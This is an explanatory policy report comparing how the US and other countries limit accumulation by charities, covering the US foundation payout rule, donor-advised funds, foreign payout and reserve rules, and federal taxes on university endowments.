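The evidence on whether the Texas rule works is thin. Charity care made up at least three-quarters of what Lown counts as community investment in Texas in 2020 to 2022, but the share was as high in Tennessee and North Carolina. None of the three states had expanded Medicaid for most of that period, so they had more uninsured patients, which could explain Texas's high share without the rule. Texas hospitals that gave back less than their tax exemptions still fell short by $643 million a year together. A highly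 profitable hospital can meet a minimum based on revenue and still receive more in tax exemptions than it gives back.

The evidence for broader state oversight is somewhat better. The Brookings study scored states on their attorney general's powers, reporting rules, board rules, and approval of new facilities. Nonprofit hospitals in higher-scoring states had better operating margins and provided more charity care. This is an association, and the score does not include charity care minimums.

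A uniform minimum could push hospitals with many poor patients closer to failure. The Congressional Research Service suggests applying it only to hospitals with enough profit to afford it. A bill in Congress, H.R. 3019, would instead require each hospital to spend at least the value of its tax exemptions on charity care, training, research and better facilities. Spending on facilities could count for no more than half of that amount.

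These minimums would not directly limit reserves, because a hospital that met them could save the rest of its surplus. The Congressional Research Service also describes a tax on hospitals' financial assets, similar to the one on rich universities. The revenue could help pay for charity care at hospitals that serve many poor patients.

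## The 5 percent payout rule for US foundations and the route around it

Federal law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5 percent of their investments on charitable purposes each year or pay a penalty tax. These are grant-making charities that usually have only one or a few donors. Hospitals and universities face no such minimum. Salmon (2023), in *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, counted about 125,000 grantmaking foundations in the United States and reported that private foundations gave away more than $105 billion in 2022. Salmon wrote for the Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association that opposes a higher minimum.

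### Why Congress set a minimum

Before 1970, charities faced only a ban on accumulating income unreasonably, which *Minimum Distribution Requirements* describes as vague and unenforceable. A donor could take a large tax deduction for a gift to his own foundation, and the foundation could invest the money for decades without making a grant. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation wrote that in such a case charity may have received "absolutely no current benefit".

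Members of Congress had been investigating foundations since the early 1950s, some of them for political reasons. Edward Cox, a Georgia congressman who supported segregation, opened an inquiry in 1952 and accused one foundation of worsening racial tensions in the South. In 1962, Wright Patman of Texas examined 534 foundations that together held more than $10 billion in assets, and the Treasury published its own report in 1965. Salmon says these reports found that most foundations obeyed the law, but that some had built up large assets while making few grants, and others had made deals that benefited insiders. *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*, by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, traces the legislation to these two decades of concern, although parts of it appeared without warning in 1969.

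The Tax Reform Act of 1969 required each foundation to pay out all its net income or 6 percent of the market value of its assets, whichever was higher. Without the 6 percent minimum, foundations whose shares paid little or no dividend would have had to distribute almost nothing. Congress had discussed 3 or 3.5 percent but chose 6, assuming that foundations would earn 8 percent a year and inflation would be 2 percent, so a foundation could pay out 6 percent forever.

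Real market returns were negative in the 1970s. Foundations argued that the rule would eventually leave them with nothing, according to *Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets*. Salmon blames the rule for the closure of almost 5,000 foundations by 1974, about 15 percent of those that existed in 1969. The rule probably doesn't explain all of these closures, because a foundation that pays out 6 percent a year and earns nothing still has 73 percent of its money after five years. The act that created the rule also taxed foundations' investment income and restricted them in other ways, so small foundations had other reasons to close.

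Congress lowered the rate to 5 percent in 1976 but kept the income test, which was harsh when inflation was high. If a foundation held bonds yielding 12 percent while prices rose 10 percent a year, it had to pay out the full 12 percent, although most of that only made up for inflation. Its endowment then lost about 9 percent of its purchasing power every year. In 1981 Congress dropped the income test for these foundations, which left a flat payout requirement of 5 percent of assets.

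### How section 4942 works

The rule is in section 4942 of the tax title of the U.S. Code, *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. A foundation works out what it owes as follows:

1. It finds the average market value of its investments over the year. It leaves out assets it uses directly for its charitable work, such as its offices or an art collection, and subtracts any debt it took on to buy the investments. If it holds a block of shares too big to sell quickly at the market price, it can mark down the value by up to 10 percent.
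2. It deducts 1.5 percent as an allowance for the cash it needs to operate, as the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies explains.
3. It takes 5 percent of the rest.
4. It subtracts the tax it owes on its investments, which is 1.39 percent of net investment income under the Internal Revenue Code's *Excise tax based on investment income*. It adds back any past grants that recipients have returned.

The foundation has until the end of the following year to spend this amount on what the law calls qualifying distributions. These include grants to most charities, purchases of buildings or equipment for charitable use, and reasonable administrative costs of charitable work, such as salaries, rent and travel. The cost of managing the investments does not count. A grant to another private foundation, or to an organization that the foundation or its insiders control, counts only if the recipient passes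 the money on by the end of the next year. With IRS approval, a foundation can also count money it sets aside for a specific project and will pay out within five years.

A foundation with $1 billion of investments and $60 million of net investment income would owe the following:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average value of investments | $1,000 million |
| Minus 1.5% cash allowance | $985 million |
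| 5% of that | $49.25 million |
| Minus excise tax of 1.39% on $60 million | $0.83 million |
| Required spending | $48.42 million |

Salmon's own worked example adds the excise tax to the requirement, but the statute subtracts it.

If this foundation spends $8 million on administration, it needs to grant only $40.4 million, or about 4 percent of its assets. Galle points out that administrative costs can include reasonable pay and travel for the donor's relatives. Salmon cites the law professor Ray Madoff, who finds this most troubling at small family foundations, where much of the administrative spending may go to the donor's family and friends.

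A foundation that spends more than it must can carry the excess forward for up to five years, according to Twin Cities Business' *How Are Foundations Spending Money?*. If the foundation in the example spent $55 million this year, it could spend $6.6 million less next year.

If the foundation spent nothing by the deadline, it would owe a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall, or $14.5 million. If it still had not made the payout 90 days after an IRS notice, it would owe a further tax of 100 percent, or $48.4 million. A foundation therefore gains nothing by openly refusing to pay out, but it can gain by finding cheaper ways to comply.

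### Whether foundations treat the minimum as a maximum

Among the 144 US foundations with more than $1 billion, the median payout in 2024 was 5.1 percent, and only 23 paid out 10 percent or more. These figures come from *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that campaigns for a higher minimum payout.

Salmon cites much higher figures. One data provider put the average payout at between 7 and 9 percent in most years from 2008 to 2018. Afik, Levy and Katz (2018) found an average of 7.25 percent among more than 12,000 foundations between 2006 and 2010. Salmon concludes that the charge of hoarding is unfounded.

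Both sets of figures can be right, because a few foundations with very high payout rates can raise the average without affecting the median. If nine foundations pay out 5 percent and a tenth pays out 35 percent, the average is 8 percent, but the median is 5. Some foundations spend most of what their donors give them each year and keep only a small fund, so their payout rates are very high. The data provider also divided each year's giving by average assets over three years, which makes payouts look larger when markets are rising.

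A foundation's age and whether it receives new gifts seem to affect its payout rate more than size alone. Galle cites *Governing private foundations using the tax law* (Sansing and Yetman 2006) for a link between age and spending rate, and cites Yoder and McAllister (2012) and Salamon (1993) for the finding that foundations with no recent gifts spend close to the legal minimum. This fits Galle's own finding that payouts drift down toward 5 percent after the last donor dies. The minimum therefore seems to work as a maximum mainly at large or old foundations that rely on their investments, and these foundations hold much of the money.

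It is harder to say what these foundations would do without the rule. US universities have no minimum and pay out an average of 4.9 percent, so some foundation boards might choose about 5 percent anyway. But in Dahiya and Yermack's data, which cover nonprofit endowments of all kinds, the median payout was 1.73 percent. The comparison is rough because most of those funds are small, but it suggests some foundations would spend less if the law let them.

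The Lilly Endowment, now the largest US foundation, paid out 3.4 percent of its assets in 2023 and 3 percent in 2024. In 2025 it reached 5 percent for the first time since 2009, according to Collins and colleagues, who say that weak enforcement and clever accounting let foundations underpay. Fast growth can innocently explain part of the shortfall, because a foundation can pay this year what it owed on last year's assets. The endowment's assets have more than doubled since 2022 because of the success of new weight-loss and diabetes drugs. If a foundation's assets grow by half in a year, a payout of 5 percent of the old value is only 3.3 percent of the new one. This delay matters less when growth is slow, so it may not explain the low payouts in every year since 2009.

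Collins and colleagues also argue that investment returns far exceed payouts, citing average foundation returns of 12 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent a year over the five years to 2025. But after a 5.1 percent payout, the five-year average return leaves 2.1 points a year, less than inflation over that period. A typical foundation that received no new gifts would have lost some purchasing power, even though its balance grew in dollars.

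The rule may also affect how foundations invest. Binfarè and Zimmerschied (2023), in *Investing with Purpose*, found that foundations took more risk because they had to pay out 5 percent while interest rates were low. A cautious portfolio would not have earned enough to cover the payout and inflation.

### The case for a higher rate and the case for permanence

Supporters of a higher minimum payout begin their argument with the tax subsidy. Galle calculates that a donor who gives a foundation $10 million of shares that have risen greatly in value can save up to $7.7 million in income, capital gains and estate taxes. Taxpayers bear that cost now, but charities may wait decades for the money. The foundation's investments also grow almost free of tax, which rewards it for delaying its giving. Galle sees a payout rule as a way to offset this incentive without taking money from charity, which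 a tax would do.

Galle also argues that a payout rule reduces agency costs. Investors often fund a new company in stages, so that its managers must show results before they get more. A foundation's managers already hold the whole fund. The faster they must spend it, the less money they control without supervision. Like Hansmann, Galle treats charitable spending as an investment. Galle expects it to return more than a foundation could earn in the markets, but nobody has measured such returns across the range of things foundations pay for.

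Collins and colleagues estimate that under a 10 percent minimum payout, the billion-dollar foundations alone would have given charities another $23.4 billion in 2024. That figure covers one year, and a foundation that spends more now will have less to spend later.

The Philanthropy Roundtable stresses this second effect. Its model compares a 12 percent minimum with the present rule and finds that after 30 years a foundation's yearly grants would be only about one-fifth as large. The formula for endowment growth gives a similar answer. Take a fund of $1 billion that earns 5 percent a year above inflation and receives no new gifts. In today's dollars:

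| Payout rate | Grants in year 1 | Grants in year 31 | Total grants over 30 years | Fund left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $50 million | $1.50 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 10% | $100 million | $21 million | $1.57 billion | $0.21 billion |
| 12% | $120 million | $14 million | $1.52 billion | $0.11 billion |

The higher rates produce larger grants for the first 13 or 14 years and smaller ones after that. Total grants over the 30 years are almost the same, but the fund that pays 5 percent still has all its money at the end. On these assumptions, a higher minimum makes sense only if grants do substantially more good when made early, or if managers waste a significant part of what they hold. The table follows a single fund. Charities as a whole would lose less in later years, because new donors keep creating foundations.

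Defenders of permanence can also point out that charities need steady support and that nobody knows which problems will be most urgent in 50 years. But the law does not require most foundations to last. The MacArthur Foundation notes that a permanent foundation has no explicit legal duty to preserve its purchasing power unless its governing documents or the donor's clear wishes require it.

### The Gates Foundation's plan to close

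In May 2025, Bill Gates announced in *My new deadline* that he would give away virtually all his wealth through the Gates Foundation within 20 years, and that the foundation would close on December 31, 2045. Its first charter had it closing several decades after its founders' deaths. Gates wrote that there were "too many urgent problems to solve" for him to hold on to the money, and that the foundation could reach its goals sooner than he had thought.

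The Gates Foundation gave away more than $100 billion in its first 25 years and plans to spend another $200 billion before it closes (Gates Foundation, *The road to 2045*, 2026). Its 2026 budget is a record $9 billion (Lake, *Gates Foundation plans to give away $9 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is about 10.5 percent of its $86 billion in assets, or about twice the legal minimum. If those assets earned 7 percent a year, the foundation could pay out about $8.1 billion a year for 20 years before the money ran out. It plans to spend an average of $10 billion a year and depends on further gifts from Gates to make up the difference.

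The foundation's board has also capped operating costs at $1.25 billion a year, about 14 percent of the budget, and the foundation will cut up to 500 of its roughly 2,375 positions by 2030. A closing date makes it harder for staff to save the foundation's money for their own security, and the main donor may still be alive to supervise them for most of the time until then.

The timing suits the foundation's work, because later grants cannot prevent children from dying now. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, wrote that rich countries had withdrawn tens of billions of dollars in aid, and that child deaths had almost certainly risen in 2025 for the first time this century. But health programs that rely on the foundation will lose one of their largest funders on a fixed date. Gates acknowledged that no foundation can replace government aid and that the world will not eradicate polio without US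 money.

Smaller foundations have closed on purpose before. The Whitaker Foundation decided in 1991 to spend everything within 15 years on building up university departments of biomedical engineering. By the time it closed in 2006, it had put more than $800 million into the field, according to *Beyond Five Percent*. Spending down has the clearest advantage in cases like this, where a specific project needs a large sum early.

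### How donor-advised funds avoid the rule

A donor who wants a foundation's tax benefits without its payout rule can open a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity called a sponsor. The sponsor may be a community foundation or an offshoot of an investment firm such as Fidelity or Vanguard. The donor gives it money or shares and takes the full tax deduction that year. The sponsor legally owns the money and invests it free of tax. The donor can recommend grants to other charities at any time, and federal law sets no deadline for making them.

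Galle calls a sponsor "a kind of condominium of private foundations". But a sponsor counts as a public charity because it collects money from many donors, so the 5 percent rule does not apply to it. Donors also get slightly better tax treatment than they would for a gift to a private foundation. The IRS began approving sponsors linked to investment firms in the early 1990s.

These accounts also give private foundations a way around their own minimum. Under section 4942, grants to organizations that a foundation controls and most grants to other private foundations don't count toward the minimum, but a sponsor usually falls into neither group. The foundation in the earlier example could therefore send $40.4 million to an account at a sponsor and meet its requirement for the year, even if the account then made no grants for decades. Galle notes that the money could even return to the foundation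 later.

Salmon describes such transfers as legal but rare. A foundation may have other reasons to make one, such as wanting to give anonymously. Still, the transfer defeats the purpose of the rule, which is to get money to working charities within about a year.

### What the average payout rate hides

The latest national figures come from the Donor Advised Fund Research Collaborative's *The Annual DAF Report 2025* (2025), which uses sponsors' tax filings for fiscal 2024. TaxProf Blog gives the main totals:

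| | Fiscal 2024 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3.56 million | +18.4% |
| Assets | $326.45 billion | +27.5% |
| Contributions | $89.64 billion | +37.3% |
| Grants | $64.89 billion | +19.0% |
| Average account | $91,611 | +7.8% |

Donors put in about $25 billion more than the accounts paid out. Even so, the report gives a payout rate of 25.3 percent, five times what a foundation must spend. This rate is the year's grants divided by the assets at the end of the previous year. Using assets at the end of the same year would give a rate of about 20 percent.

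A sponsor's average payout rate can be high even when most of its accounts make no grants. Suppose a sponsor has five accounts. Four hold $25,000 each at the start of the year and make no grants. The fifth starts empty, receives $25,000 in January and grants all of it in December. The sponsor has paid out $25,000 on opening assets of $100,000, a rate of 25 percent, but none of that $100,000 has reached a charity.

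A sponsor's assets can also grow quickly while its payout rate is very high. Charityvest, a small sponsor, reported a payout rate of 118 percent in 2025, but its assets grew by 84 percent because donors put in $265 million and it granted $119 million.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that sponsors of donor-advised funds send billions of dollars in payouts each year to other sponsors of such funds. Each transfer raises the payout rate without giving a working charity anything.

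Tax filings do not show how many accounts are inactive, because sponsors report only combined totals for their accounts. Older IRS data that Galle cites show that about one-fifth of sponsors had an average payout rate of zero. Many of those sponsors may be small, so the figure does not show what share of accounts or money is idle. It also leaves out idle accounts at sponsors that did make payouts.

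Large sponsors pay out more slowly than the national average. Collins and colleagues studied four of the biggest: Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable, DAFgiving360 and the National Philanthropic Trust. In 2025 these held an average of $6.84 for every dollar they granted, compared with about $5 for all sponsors in fiscal 2024. Since 2017 their assets have grown about 64 percent faster than their grants.

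### How the sponsors defend themselves

Sponsors reply that their donors are giving more than ever. Fidelity Charitable's donors recommended $18.3 billion in grants in 2025, 23 percent more than the year before and more than twice as much as in 2020, according to Chariot's *Top 8 Takeaways from Fidelity Charitable's 2026 Giving Report*. The money went to nearly 227,000 nonprofits. DAFgiving360 granted nearly $10 billion, and 54 percent of its donors supported a charity they had not supported before, according to Pulse 2.0's *DAFgiving360 Donors Grant Nearly $10 Billion to Charities*.

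They can also point out that donor-advised funds pay out faster than foundations. Chariot compares the 25.3 percent rate with 8.1 percent for private foundations. This is a fair reply to the claim that the accounts as a group only store money. Many donors use an account for convenience, for example to give shares in one transaction and spread the proceeds among charities over a year or two. But the comparison does not answer the complaint about accounts that pay nothing, and a minimum payout would hardly affect active donors because they already exceed it.

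Recent tax changes make current growth harder to interpret. Many donors made several years' worth of gifts in 2025, before new limits on deductions took effect in 2026. If they now draw down their accounts, grants will rise relative to assets over the next few years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that grants were already up in the first two months of 2026.

Sponsors and financial advisers also have reasons not to hurry donors. At DAFgiving360, 77 percent of the assets are in accounts associated with an adviser. Advisers commonly charge a percentage of the assets they manage, so they earn less when a client gives the money away. But high payouts are possible. Daffy, a newer sponsor, reported a payout rate of 55 percent in 2025, and more than 45 percent of donations through it are recurring.

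### Reform proposals in 2026

Congress has considered smaller changes than raising the rate. A 2003 House bill would have stopped foundations from counting administrative costs toward the 5 percent. In 2021, Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which would have stopped foundations from counting grants to donor-advised funds or the administrative costs of employing family members. Neither bill became law.

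The Treasury and the IRS indicated in 2022 that they were looking at foundations' use of donor-advised funds, but as of February 2026, section 4942 still contained no exception for grants to the funds' sponsors. In *Prospects for Increased Foundation Payout in 2026*, the Institute for Policy Studies finds it hard to imagine Congress raising the minimum soon. It expects lobbying by old foundations and by sponsors linked to investment firms, together with political misuse of the IRS, to block even modest rule changes.

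## How other countries limit accumulation by charities

Governments outside the United States use four main kinds of rule to limit how much charities save. Canada and Australia require charities to pay out a minimum share of their assets. Germany sets a deadline for spending income, Japan caps the assets a charity may hold without a stated use, and the regulator in England and Wales asks trustees to explain what they keep and why.

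A hypothetical charity can show how much each rule requires. It has $100 million in investments, or the equivalent in local currency. It earns $5 million a year in interest and dividends and spends $4 million, all on grants to working charities. It could keep up that spending for 25 years with no income, yet it saves another $1 million every year.

### A yearly share of assets: Canada and Australia

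Canada's minimum payout, called the disbursement quota, applies to registered charities in general, including universities and hospitals, whereas the US rule covers only private foundations. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Disbursement quota calculation*, a charity averages the value over the previous 24 months of the property it does not use for its charitable work or administration. It must spend 3.5 percent of the first $1 million of that average and 5 percent of the rest.

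The example charity would have to spend $35,000 for the first million and $4.95 million for the other $99 million, or $4.985 million in all. That is almost $1 million more than it spends now, and its savings would nearly stop growing. Before 2023, Canada applied 3.5 percent to the whole amount, so the charity would have had to spend only $3.5 million and would not have needed to change its spending.

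Canada is stricter than the United States about overheads. According to Community Foundations of Canada's *Understanding Your Disbursement Quota*, Parliament amended the law to state explicitly that administration and management costs do not count toward the quota.

In 2021 the Department of Finance Canada reported in its *Backgrounder for Disbursement Quota Consultation* that the large majority of Canadian charities met the disbursement quota. The tax agency's main means of enforcement was to revoke a charity's registration, which is drastic when the shortfall is modest.

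A charity can also meet the quota without drawing on its savings. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Meeting the disbursement quota*, everything a charity spends on its own charitable activities counts. A university with a $1 billion endowment must spend about $50 million a year. If it spends $500 million a year on teaching, funded by fees and government grants, it meets the quota ten times over without touching the endowment. The quota therefore puts pressure mainly on foundations and other charities that spend little compared with what they own.

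A charity can also lower its quota by buying buildings for its work, because property in charitable use does not count. If the example charity spent $20 million on such premises, its quota would fall to $3.985 million, and its present spending would be enough to meet it. Community Foundations of Canada notes that the quota applies to a charity as a whole, not to each fund within it. A sponsor of donor-advised funds can therefore comply while some of its accounts pay out nothing.

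Australia's minimum distribution applies to a narrower group, giving funds. These trusts, until recently called ancillary funds, exist only to pass money to charities and other bodies that can receive tax-deductible gifts. Private giving funds resemble US private foundations, and public ones raise money from the public. Philanthropy Australia's *Changes to the minimum distribution for Giving Funds* lists the existing minimums as 5 percent of net assets for private funds and 4 percent for public ones.

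In February 2026 the Australian Treasury (2026) announced a single payout rate of 6 percent, which it presented as a fair return for the tax deduction that donors receive up front. The rate will apply from the first financial year after the government amends its guidelines for the funds, and existing funds will then have two more years to comply, according to the law firm Cooper Grace Ward (2026). Funds will be able to average their payouts over three years.

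The example charity would just meet the present minimum if it were a public giving fund, but would have to pay out another $1 million if it were private. A 6 percent minimum would require it to pay out $6 million in either case. That is more than its income, so it would have to sell investments every year. Unless its investments rose in value, the fund would shrink by about 1 percent a year at first.

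Charities are expected to gain $100 million, according to the Institute of Community Directors Australia's *$100 million in new charity funding unlocked*. The article also reports objections from Australian Philanthropic Services, which works with donors who have such funds. Its chief executive, Judith Fiander, said that many of its clients already paid out well above 5 percent, which she called "a minimum, not a ceiling". If so, the increase will affect only funds that stay near the minimum. Fiander also pointed to a Treasury paper, according to which higher rates maximize payouts over the short term. As with US foundations, a higher rate now means smaller grants later.

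The Australian rule has few loopholes for the funds it covers, because they cannot do charitable work themselves and so cannot count running costs as charity. But a fund can ask the tax commissioner for a lower minimum, according to *Taxation and the not-for-profit sector* (2025), a paper by Inland Revenue, New Zealand's tax department. The minimum applies only to giving funds, not to other charities, however much they save.

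### A deadline for spending income: Germany

German law requires a tax-exempt organization to use its income for its stated purposes by the end of the second year after the year it receives the money. The rule applies to income, not to what the organization owns. According to the website Tiefgang, income includes donations, membership fees and business profits, and organizations usually prove compliance with a statement showing how they used each year's money.

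Taken alone, this rule would force the example charity to spend its entire $5 million. But section 62 of the German Fiscal Code permits several reserves:

- money for a specific project that the charity needs more time to carry out
- money to replace buildings, vehicles or equipment
- a "free" reserve for any purpose, which can take up to a third of each year's net investment income and 10 percent of most other income

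Gifts that donors intend as endowment are also exempt from the deadline. The free reserve alone lets the example charity keep $1.67 million a year. It has to spend only $3.33 million and already spends $4 million, so it can keep adding $1 million to its savings every year.

The free reserve helps a charity keep up with inflation. In the example, $1.67 million is enough to protect a $100 million fund against inflation of 1.7 percent a year, but a charity can use the reserve even if inflation is lower. The deadline also does not apply to increases in the value of investments, so a charity can hold shares that pay small dividends and keep the gains if their price rises.

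In 2024 the German government planned to abolish the deadline. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, objected, as did the Deutscher Paritätischer Wohlfahrtsverband, a large welfare association. In its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, *Reform des Gemeinnützigkeitsrecht* (2025), the association asked the government to keep the rule but allow more time and exempt more small organizations.

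The government settled for raising the income limit for exemption from the deadline from €45,000 to €100,000 a year (Doedt, 2026, *Steueränderungsgesetz 2025*). The Finance Ministry estimates, in a text published by Stadt Ratingen (2025), that this frees about 90 percent of tax-exempt organizations from the deadline. The change matters little for large fortunes, because organizations with so little income are unlikely to build them.

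### A cap on idle assets: Japan

Japan's public interest corporations are associations and foundations that the authorities have certified as serving the public. Before a reform took effect in April 2025, about 9,700 of them held 31 trillion yen in assets and spent 5 trillion yen a year on programs, according to the government's English outline on Japanese Law Translation. Two rules limit their savings, and the reform loosened both.

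Under the first rule, a corporation's income was not supposed to exceed its costs. If it did, the corporation had two years to use up the surplus and could not set it against earlier losses, according to PwC's newsletter on the reform, *新公益法人制度における財務規律の柔軟化・明確化* (2025). Income and costs now have to balance only over the medium term, which Miyagi Prefecture's *2025公益法人制度改革* (2024) puts at about ten years. A corporation can also pay a surplus into a fund for future programs, and the payment counts as a cost.

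The second rule caps assets without a specified use, which the law used to call idle assets. The cap used to be one year's program costs and is now the average yearly cost over the past five years, which makes it steadier. If a corporation that normally spends $4 million a year spends $2 million in one bad year, the old cap would fall to $2 million and the new one to $3.6 million. According to the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, the reform also exempts reserves for disasters and other unforeseeable events, but a corporation must publish its reasons for holding them.

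The effect on the example charity depends almost entirely on how it labels its money. Its cap is $4 million. If it has assigned no use to its investments, it is $96 million over the limit, and no other country's rule would require nearly as much. If it has formally committed the investments to producing income for its grants, none of them count toward the cap. The surplus rule still applies to the extra $1 million a year, but the charity can put that money into a fund for future programs.

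National figures suggest that labels also matter in practice. The corporations hold assets equal to about six years of program costs, while the cap is about one year. Some of those assets are buildings and equipment, but unless many corporations are breaking the law, most of the sector's wealth must fall outside the cap. The cap still forces boards to decide what their money is for, and an auditor or official can then ask whether they are using it that way.

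### A duty to explain: England and Wales

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, sets no limit on their savings. Its guidance, *Charity reserves*, says that no single level or range of reserves suits every charity. Trustees should choose a level that fits their charity's circumstances, or decide that it needs none, and explain the choice in a written policy. The Commission advises them to publish the policy even if the law does not require it, and to state exactly what the reserves are for and when the charity would use them. Trustees also have a general duty to spend income within a reasonable time, but no fixed deadline.

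The example charity would not have to spend anything more. It might not even have to account for most of its wealth in its reserves policy, because "reserves" means money that trustees are free to spend on any of the charity's purposes, which excludes permanent endowment. If a donor gave the $100 million as permanent endowment, the charity could truthfully report almost no reserves.

Many charities explain their reserves poorly. For *Charity reserves policies*, the Charity Commission checked the annual reports of a sample of charities with incomes above £500,000. Some gave only a sentence or two, and others discussed their funds at such length that they were hard to follow. Fewer than two-thirds gave the required information, and fewer than a quarter stated the correct amount of reserves. The Commission found that many trustees confused reserves with all unrestricted funds, including money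 tied up in buildings, and so may have thought they had more to fall back on than they did. It worries at least as much about charities that save too little as about those that save too much. A duty to explain can help with both, but only if the figures are right and somebody reads them.

### The same charity under each rule

| Rule | Required spending | Extra spending | Easiest way to keep saving |
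|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, planned 6% | $6.0 million | $2.0 million | Stay outside the giving fund rules |
| Australia, private fund at 5% | $5.0 million | $1.0 million | Stay outside the giving fund rules |
| Canada | $4.985 million | $0.985 million | Move money into property for charitable use |
| Japan | $5.0 million a year on average | $1.0 million | Pay surpluses into a fund for future programs |
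| Australia, public fund at 4% | $4.0 million | None | Already complies |
| Germany | $3.33 million | None | Use the free reserve |
| England and Wales | No fixed amount | None | Explain the policy |

The Japanese figure assumes that the charity has assigned a use to all its investments.

This order depends on the charity's income. If its investments paid $9 million a year instead of $5 million, Germany would require $6 million, as much as Australia's planned rate. If they paid only $2 million, Germany would require $1.33 million, while Canada would still require nearly $5 million. A rule based on income is easier on charities in bad years, but they can avoid it more easily than a rule based on assets by choosing investments that pay little.

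### New Zealand's decision against a minimum

New Zealand has twice considered and rejected a minimum payout since 2019. Its charities can save without limit, and their investment income is generally untaxed. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2022) found that 21,753 charities had net assets of $51 billion, nearly three times their yearly spending. Some of the richest gave away very little. One family foundation distributed 8 percent of its $23 million surplus in 2017. Of 20 charity-owned businesses in trades unrelated to their charitable purpose, five made no grants or donations.

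Officials considered requiring all but the smallest charities to distribute 5 percent of their net assets each year. Most of the people they consulted objected. Charities warned that a minimum would encourage some to give no more than required, push others into riskier investments, and shrink funds meant to last forever. Iwi, or Māori tribes, which hold assets from settlements with the government, said they were saving to support their members over 500 years or more.

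The officials concluded that a minimum payout would be disproportionate, given the limited evidence that charities were saving for improper reasons. But they also acknowledged that nobody had investigated whether the low payouts were proper, which weakens this argument. They recommended instead that larger charities report why they hold accumulated funds, and the government agreed in June 2022. The officials noted that the reporting would help only if the public, journalists or the regulator used the information.

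The question came up again in 2025, a year after the reports began, when Inland Revenue suggested a minimum payout for charities that donors control, citing the rules in Australia, Canada and the United States. It was concerned about arrangements in which a donor gives money to such a charity and claims a tax credit, and the charity invests the money straight back in the donor's business. The charity may then receive no cash for many years.

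A second consultation ran from November 2025 to early February 2026. According to Parry Field Lawyers' *Reflections and summary of key issues identified in IRD consultation on Charities*, respondents supported a minimum in principle but generally thought 5 percent of assets was too high. They preferred a rule based on income, with exemptions and averaging over several years. Their least favorite option was a cap on tax concessions for gifts to donor-controlled charities.

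In May 2026 the government dropped the minimum and chose a broader cap. Upston and Watts (2026) announced in *Improving tax rules for charities* that donors would be able to claim tax credits on no more than $100,000 of gifts a year, whichever charities they support. Parliament passed the cap under urgency. The charity lawyer Sue Barker welcomed the end of work on a minimum but objected that the government had not properly consulted on the cap. She would prefer stronger enforcement of trustees' existing duties (Barker 2026).

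The credit is worth a third of the gift. A donor with enough taxable income who gives $3 million to a charity she controls can now claim $1 million. Under the cap, she will be able to claim $33,333. The cap makes setting up a charity for the tax credit much less attractive, but it also reduces the credit for large gifts to charities that spend the money at once. It does not require any charity to spend what it already has.

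## US federal pressure on university endowments, 2008 to 2026

Unlike Canada, the United States has never required its universities to pay out a minimum share of their endowments. Leading senators raised the idea of a 5 percent minimum in 2008. Congress later taxed the investment income of the richest private universities instead, at 1.4 percent from 2018 and up to 8 percent from 2026.

### The Senate's letters to 136 colleges

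In 2007 tuition was rising faster than inflation, while hundreds of endowments were growing at double-digit rates. The Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax law, held a hearing on endowments that September. In January 2008 its chairman, Max Baucus, and its senior Republican, Chuck Grassley, wrote to the 136 colleges with endowments of at least $500 million. They requested ten years of figures on tuition, student aid, returns and payouts. They also asked about any bonuses that presidents or investment managers received for endowment growth, and asked any college that paid out less than 5 percent to explain how this met the needs of its current students.

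Senator Chuck Grassley's office (2008) published the letter with a statement that the answers would help Congress decide whether to require a payout. Grassley asked whether a student should have to wash dishes to pay tuition when "his college has a billion dollars in the bank".

Harvard, Yale and Dartmouth had announced more student aid between the hearing and the letter, and Stanford followed in February. Scrutiny may have prompted these increases, though the four universities also compete for the same students. The president of the Association of American Universities replied that endowments had to serve students and faculty "for generations and centuries to come" (AAU (2008)), which is the argument from fairness between generations.

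The committee had not formally considered a 5 percent rule when Schwenk, a student journalist, reported that it was reviewing the replies. The financial crisis then ended the rapid endowment growth that had prompted the inquiry. In *Congress Has Increased the Tax on College and University Endowments*, the economist Baum (2025) writes that colleges responded to the crash by cutting financial aid and other spending and looking for new income.

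Baum also doubts that a 5 percent rule would work. A university that takes $40 million a year from a $1 billion endowment could comply without spending any more by taking $50 million and putting $10 million of its tuition revenue into a new reserve. Canada's rule has the same weakness.

### The 1.4 percent tax of 2017

Some later proposals were meant to make colleges spend more on students. In 2016, Representative Tom Reed proposed that colleges with endowments of more than $1 billion spend a quarter of their endowment earnings on student grants or pay a 30 percent tax on their investment income.

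The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 contained no such condition. It imposed a flat 1.4 percent tax on the net investment income of private colleges with at least 500 tuition-paying students and $500,000 of assets per student. The rate is close to the 1.39 percent that private foundations pay, but colleges don't have to meet the minimum payout required of foundations. In 2023 the tax raised about $380 million from 56 institutions. Princeton Alumni Weekly notes that lawmakers first considered using such a tax to help students pay for college, but the money goes into the government's general funds.

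### How the 2025 tax works

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of the endowment tax with a top rate of 21 percent. Harvard Magazine's *How Will Federal Actions Affect Harvard’s Finances?* (2025) estimated that a rate of 21.4 percent, which Congress discussed that May, would cost Harvard $850 million a year, more than it received in federal research funding. The Senate cut the top rate to 8 percent, and President Trump signed the law on July 4.

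The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke sets out the conditions in Troutman Pepper Locke's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). The tax covers a private college or university if:

- it had at least 3,000 tuition-paying students in the previous tax year
- more than half of its tuition-paying students are in the United States
- it has at least $500,000 of assets per student

The last figure comes from this calculation:

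assets per student = market value of assets at the end of the previous year ÷ number of students

The assets exclude any that the university uses directly for its work, such as classrooms. The number of students includes those who pay no tuition, and part-time students count as fractions. A university that makes tuition free for more students therefore reduces its number of tuition-paying students without raising its assets per student.

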